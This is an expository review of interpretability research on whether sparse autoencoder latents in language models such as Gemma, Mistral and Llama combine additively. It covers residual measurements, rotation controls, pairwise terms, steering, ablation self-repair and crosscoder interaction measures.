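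Ma and colleagues prove that the residual is exactly the share of variance due to interactions if each latent stays or goes independently. With a half chance of keeping each latent, the pairs contribute

$$\frac{1}{16\,V}\sum_{i<j} \big(\text{mean of } \Delta_{ij}\big)^2$$

where $V$ is the variance of the output and $\Delta_{ij}$ is the second difference for latents $i$ and $j$, averaged over the possible states of the other 14. Larger groups contribute similar terms.

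Sixteen latents have 65,536 subsets, so the researchers sampled 384 subsets per prompt. They fitted the effects on 256 of these and tested the predictions on the other 128. The main experiments used Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on six tasks, including copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact.

The median residual was positive in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, as expected for a nonlinear network. The positive residuals are not an artefact of the method, because the same procedure gave practically zero when a linear function replaced the rest of the model. In the 18 main combinations, the medians ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so the latents' individual effects explained roughly 92% to 98% of the variance.

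Latents can interact noticeably even with a residual of 0.02. If all 16 latents had equal average effects and interacted only in pairs, each latent's effect would typically vary by about 20% of its average, depending on which others were present. With a residual of 0.082, it would vary by about 42%.

The residual also depends on the layer. The main results come from about two thirds to three quarters of the way through each model. In the earliest layers tested, the medians were between 0.11 and 0.32. The residual was smaller in the latest layers than in the earliest in eight of nine comparisons, probably in part because later activations pass through fewer remaining nonlinear layers.

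### Rotating the latents

The residuals could be low only because the later layers are nearly linear over the range tested, in which case any way of splitting the activation would give nearly additive effects. To check this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions, the columns of $D$, with 16 mixtures of them, the columns of $DQ$. Here $Q$ is a random rotation that satisfies $Q\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$, which keeps the total the same.

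With three contributions, for example, the mixtures could be

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\delta_1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\delta_2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\delta_3, \qquad \tfrac{2}{3}\delta_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\delta_2 - \tfrac{1}{3}\delta_3, \qquad -\tfrac{1}{3}\delta_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\delta_2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\delta_3$$

They add up to $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \delta_3$ and span the same space, but none of them corresponds to a single latent.

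The original latents had a lower median residual than the rotated mixtures in all 18 comparisons. The gap was large in some and tiny in others:

| Model and task | Latents | Rotated mixtures | Prompts where latents did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, subject–verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 100% |
| Mistral, gendered pronouns | 0.0243 | 0.1411 | 98% |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 0.0630 | 0.1776 | 100% |
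| Gemma, copying a name | 0.0410 | 0.0833 | 98% |
| Gemma, finding the indirect object | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 66% |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 54% |

So the additivity depends on both the latents and the network. This is good evidence that an autoencoder's directions play some role in later computation, since training never used the model's output to choose them.

It is weaker evidence that the latents are the network's own units. Keeping only the first mixture above would leave the second latent at minus a third of its strength, and a ReLU encoder never produces negative values. Keeping a subset of real latents gives a state more like those the network produces on ordinary text. The latents' advantage may come from this resemblance, so a different dictionary with non-negative strengths would be a stronger baseline than a random rotation.

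Additivity also doesn't imply that the latents are reusable parts. Suppose the network responds to Starbucks in a way it doesn't respond to stars or coffee. This response is an interaction if the dictionary has separate star and coffee latents, but an individual effect if it has a Starbucks latent. A dictionary full of compound latents could therefore have a very low residual without showing anything about how the compounds relate to their parts.

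Reconstruction error predicted additivity poorly. In a comparison of six autoencoders at one layer of Gemma 3 1B, additive predictions got the direction of an effect wrong in more cases on prompts with higher residuals, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.43. The correlations between the number of these errors and the share of variance that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct were between −0.11 and −0.01.

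### What pairs add

Ma and colleagues also fitted a model with a coefficient for each of the 120 pairs of latents. They compared the predicted ranking of the held-out subsets with the true one, using a rank correlation they call rank fidelity. Average rank fidelity rose from 0.978 to 0.996, and it improved in all 18 combinations. The gap between the output of the subset predicted to be highest and that of the best available subset fell from 2.7% of the output's range to 0.5%.

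A model with 120 more coefficients might do better simply because it is more flexible. As a control, the researchers replaced the pair terms with 120 randomly chosen terms for groups of three. The pair terms predicted the ranking better in all 18 combinations. Pairs are also easier to use in an explanation than larger groups, because a reader can check them one at a time.

The gain is real but small, since the additive model already ranked the subsets very well. Pairs also accounted for less of the residual in early layers. For copying, factual recall and the indirect object, they accounted for 34% to 69% at the earliest layers and 71% to 86% at the latest.

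### Adding directions that were not there

Steering is a different case because it adds directions that the prompt may not have activated. Ma and colleagues took 16 latents that earlier researchers had published for steering Llama 3.1 8B and added 1,024 combinations of them at fixed strengths. They measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects.

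| | Individual effects only | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Additivity residual | 0.642 | 0.389 |
| Rank fidelity | 0.587 | 0.779 |

The latents' individual effects explained only about a third of the variance here. Including pairs of latents helped a lot overall, but not in every subject. Rank fidelity rose from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but fell from 0.51 to 0.42 in law. The size of the residual is uncertain, since a smaller run with the same 16 latents gave 0.78.

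Latents that are already active would plausibly behave more additively because removing some of them leaves the activation between states that often occur in the network, while adding new ones can push it into a state unlike those. Smaller changes should also be more nearly additive. In a smooth function, individual effects grow in proportion to the size of a small change and pair effects grow with its square, so halving the change should cut the residual to about a quarter. When the researchers subtracted only half of each removed contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine combinations, though this does not show that it fell to about a quarter.

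Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) provide indirect support in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They built artificial activations by replacing each active latent with another that was about equally common, then gradually moved real activations towards them. GPT-2's final layer changed most sharply after about 50 steps on average, compared with 41 when the target was another real activation. The average fell to 43 when the replacements' directions had similar angles to the strongest latent. The network therefore responds differently to latents that belong together than to an arbitrary collection, although the experiment did not measure whether their effects add.

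Still, the two residuals aren't directly comparable. The steering experiment added its 16 directions at 16 different layers, so adding a direction at an early layer could change the activations to which later directions were added. It also measured accuracy instead of a score. Suppose the right answer's score is 1 point below the highest, and each of two directions raises it by 0.6. Neither direction changes the model's answer alone, but both together do, so accuracy shows an interaction even though the effects on the score are additive. A fair comparison would add and remove latents at the same layer and measure the same score.

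Other experiments confirm that combined steering often works poorly, but not necessarily because of interactions. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that each trait became weaker as more were steered at once, and that with four traits most methods had no effect or the opposite of the intended one. With some methods the text also became more coherent, which suggests that the steering was too weak. *ORBIT* (2026) points to directions that partly oppose each other, such as "concise" and "expert", which have a cosine similarity of −0.45. If both have length 1, their sum extends only 0.55 along "concise". Someone who had measured how "expert" alone affects conciseness could have predicted this cancellation by addition.

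### What removing a latent can show

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that when individual attention heads were removed, later components often made up for part of the loss. This compensation varied from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. A small effect after removing a latent might therefore mean that the latent is unimportant, or that later components compensated for its removal.

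Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that other components don't take over when one is ablated. In each of four models, they identified one or two neurons that carried much of the signal for whether a statement was true or false, and varied this signal in steps instead of deleting it. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably and nearly in proportion to the signal. Of these, 52 already opposed the signal in the undisturbed model, so weakening the signal weakened their opposition.

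This kind of compensation is compatible with additive effects. If a latent raises a score by 3 and a later component always cancels a third of that, the latent's net effect is 2, and it can still add to the net effects of other latents. Latents interact when the later component's response stops being proportional, as it did when Ahmad and colleagues pushed the signal beyond its natural range.

The strength of an intervention can determine whether an interaction appears. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) reports an extreme case in DNABERT-2, a model trained on DNA sequences. Deleting two rows of the model's weights together raised its loss by 2.04, while deleting each one separately raised it by a total of only 0.03. Partly suppressing the rows instead of deleting them reduced the interaction from 2.01 to 0.05. Subtracting a latent's whole contribution could similarly produce an interaction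 that a weaker intervention would not, although this experiment tested rows of weights and not latents.

Removing two latents together can have less effect than the sum of the separate removals because each latent needs the other. This is the case for the star and coffee latents, which have a joint loss of 3.5 against a predicted 5.5. Two latents that can replace each other produce the opposite pattern, as in DNABERT-2. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that removing two latents from the same biological pathway always had less effect than the sum of the separate removals. The paper interprets this as redundancy, but the same result could occur if the latents need each other.

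### Combining a country with a relation

Strict composition requires parts that a network can reuse in new combinations. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested something close to such reuse by changing two parts of a question inside Gemma 2 2B. For example, on a prompt about China's currency, they switched off latents for China and currency and amplified others for Nigeria and capital cities. The model's top answer became "Abuja", with a probability of 70%.

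They found these groups of latents through co-occurrence. For each prompt, they took the five strongest latents at every token and layer. They linked two latents in neighbouring layers if their strengths across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9, then discarded latents that were active on more than 1% of ordinary text. Each connected group that remained was a candidate for representing a country or a relation. For countries, they kept only the latents that appeared with all three relations (capital, currency and language), which makes it less likely that the Nigeria group contains a latent for Abuja.

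The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer after each kind of change:

| Task | New concept, same relation | Same concept, new relation | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating 11 words into three languages | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing eight verbs in five ways | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The country results are the paper's best evidence that a model can use the same parts in different combinations. Changing the latents changed the answer predictably, which is stronger evidence than co-occurrence. But the researchers chose the groups partly by how compositional their effects were, and they tuned the steering strengths. The figures therefore show what well-chosen groups can do, but not how often latents that fire together form usable parts. Using a single latent for each country and relation already worked in 75% of the double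 changes.

Producing "Abuja" also doesn't require an interaction. Suppose the Nigeria group adds 3 points to "Abuja", "Lagos" and "naira", and the capital group adds 3 points to "Abuja", "Beijing" and "Paris". "Abuja" then scores highest, with 6 points, although the two effects only add. Deng and colleagues' observations fit this account quite well. After they switched off the China group, the model's top answers were capitals of other countries, and after they switched off the capital group, its top answers included "China".

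The failures are also consistent with additive effects. No fixed list of words contains the right answer for every verb's past tense or every word's opposite, so a relation such as "past tense" cannot work just by raising the scores of suitable answers. When the researchers changed both the verb and the relation, they never succeeded with past tenses or antonyms, and succeeded in only 2% of cases with synonyms. They succeeded in 79% of cases with the verb's first letter, which has few possible answers. To test additivity directly, they would have to record the score of "Abuja" with neither group amplified, each amplified alone, and both amplified.

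### Interactions inside the network

The experiments described so far measure interactions at the end of the network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tests for them at individual neurons, using a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several layers from a single code, with a separate additive decoder for each layer. If the network processed each latent separately, researchers could predict one layer from another by processing the latents one at a time and adding the results. The error of this prediction therefore measures interaction.

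To make the calculation practical, the researchers approximate each neuron by the latent that contributes most to its input, and treat the contributions of the other latents as error. If latent $i$ dominates neuron $k$, the interaction with latent $j$ is

$$I_k(i, j) = \frac{\|w^{\text{out}}_k\|}{N}\,|u_j\, m_{jk}|$$

where $u_j$ is the strength of latent $j$, $m_{jk}$ is the input that it gives the neuron per unit of strength, $w^{\text{out}}_k$ is the vector that the neuron writes and $N$ is a normalising constant.

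This measure can be large even when there is no interaction in the sense of a second difference. Take a ReLU neuron with no constant and two latents:

| Inputs from the two latents | Output for both | Sum of separate outputs | Second difference | Input that counts as interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 and −2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |

The measure gives both cases the same value because it comes from an upper bound on the error. As a check, the researchers repeated their removal experiments with Dhamdhere and colleagues' Shapley–Taylor index, which does use second differences, and got qualitatively similar results.

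In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the dominant latent supplied an average of only 30% of the total input to a neuron, measured in absolute value. Training crosscoders with a penalty on the other latents' inputs raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. When the researchers kept only the dominant latent at each neuron and token in the second layer, crosscoders trained with a moderate penalty preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty.

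Only the way of dividing the network's activations changed between the two cases, so the amount of interaction is partly a property of the dictionary, as the rotation test also suggests. Reducing interaction is useful for anyone who wants to study latents separately. But the penalty may also reward merging latents, since a compound latent that replaces two others leaves fewer to interact at each neuron. Language models could describe the penalised latents about as accurately as the ordinary ones, but this doesn't show whether latents were merged, because a compound latent such as the Starbucks one is also easy to describe.

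The method's explicit formula applies only to feed-forward layers. It does not yet cover attention or layer normalisation, where combining information from different tokens would matter most.

### Separating the decoder from the later layers

An interaction can appear in the output either because the activation for a compound differs from the sum of its parts, or because the later layers respond nonlinearly to an activation that is exactly a sum. Only the first would justify including anything beyond the parts in a decoder.

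Researchers could separate the two with the activations from four texts: $x_{sc}$ for Starbucks, $x_s$ for a star, $x_c$ for coffee and $x_0$ for neither. If the parts simply added, the activation for Starbucks would be $\tilde{x} = x_s + x_c - x_0$. Let $G$ be the score that the rest of the network computes from an activation. The total interaction is then

$$\underbrace{G(x_{sc}) - G(\tilde{x})}_{\text{from the activation}} \;+\; \underbrace{G(\tilde{x}) - G(x_s) - G(x_c) + G(x_0)}_{\text{from the later layers}}$$

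In the earlier example, the scores for neither, star and coffee were 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and the plain sum gave 4.5. Suppose the real activation for Starbucks also contains a brand component and gives 6.0. The total interaction is 3.5, of which 1.5 comes from the activation and 2.0 from the later layers.

The additivity residual measures only interactions of the second kind, because Ma and colleagues build every test activation by adding fixed contributions to a fixed remainder. The pair terms that improve their predictions describe how the later layers respond to these sums. Those interactions would be the same even if a decoder reconstructed every activation perfectly by addition. The crosscoder measure also concerns how neurons respond to a sum of latents. The country experiment never compares an activation with the sum of its parts, and neither does the steering test of Koromilas and colleagues,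 which added only the plain sum of two directions.

Even an interaction in the activation would not require a product, because an additive decoder could use a brand latent to add the 1.5 points in the example.
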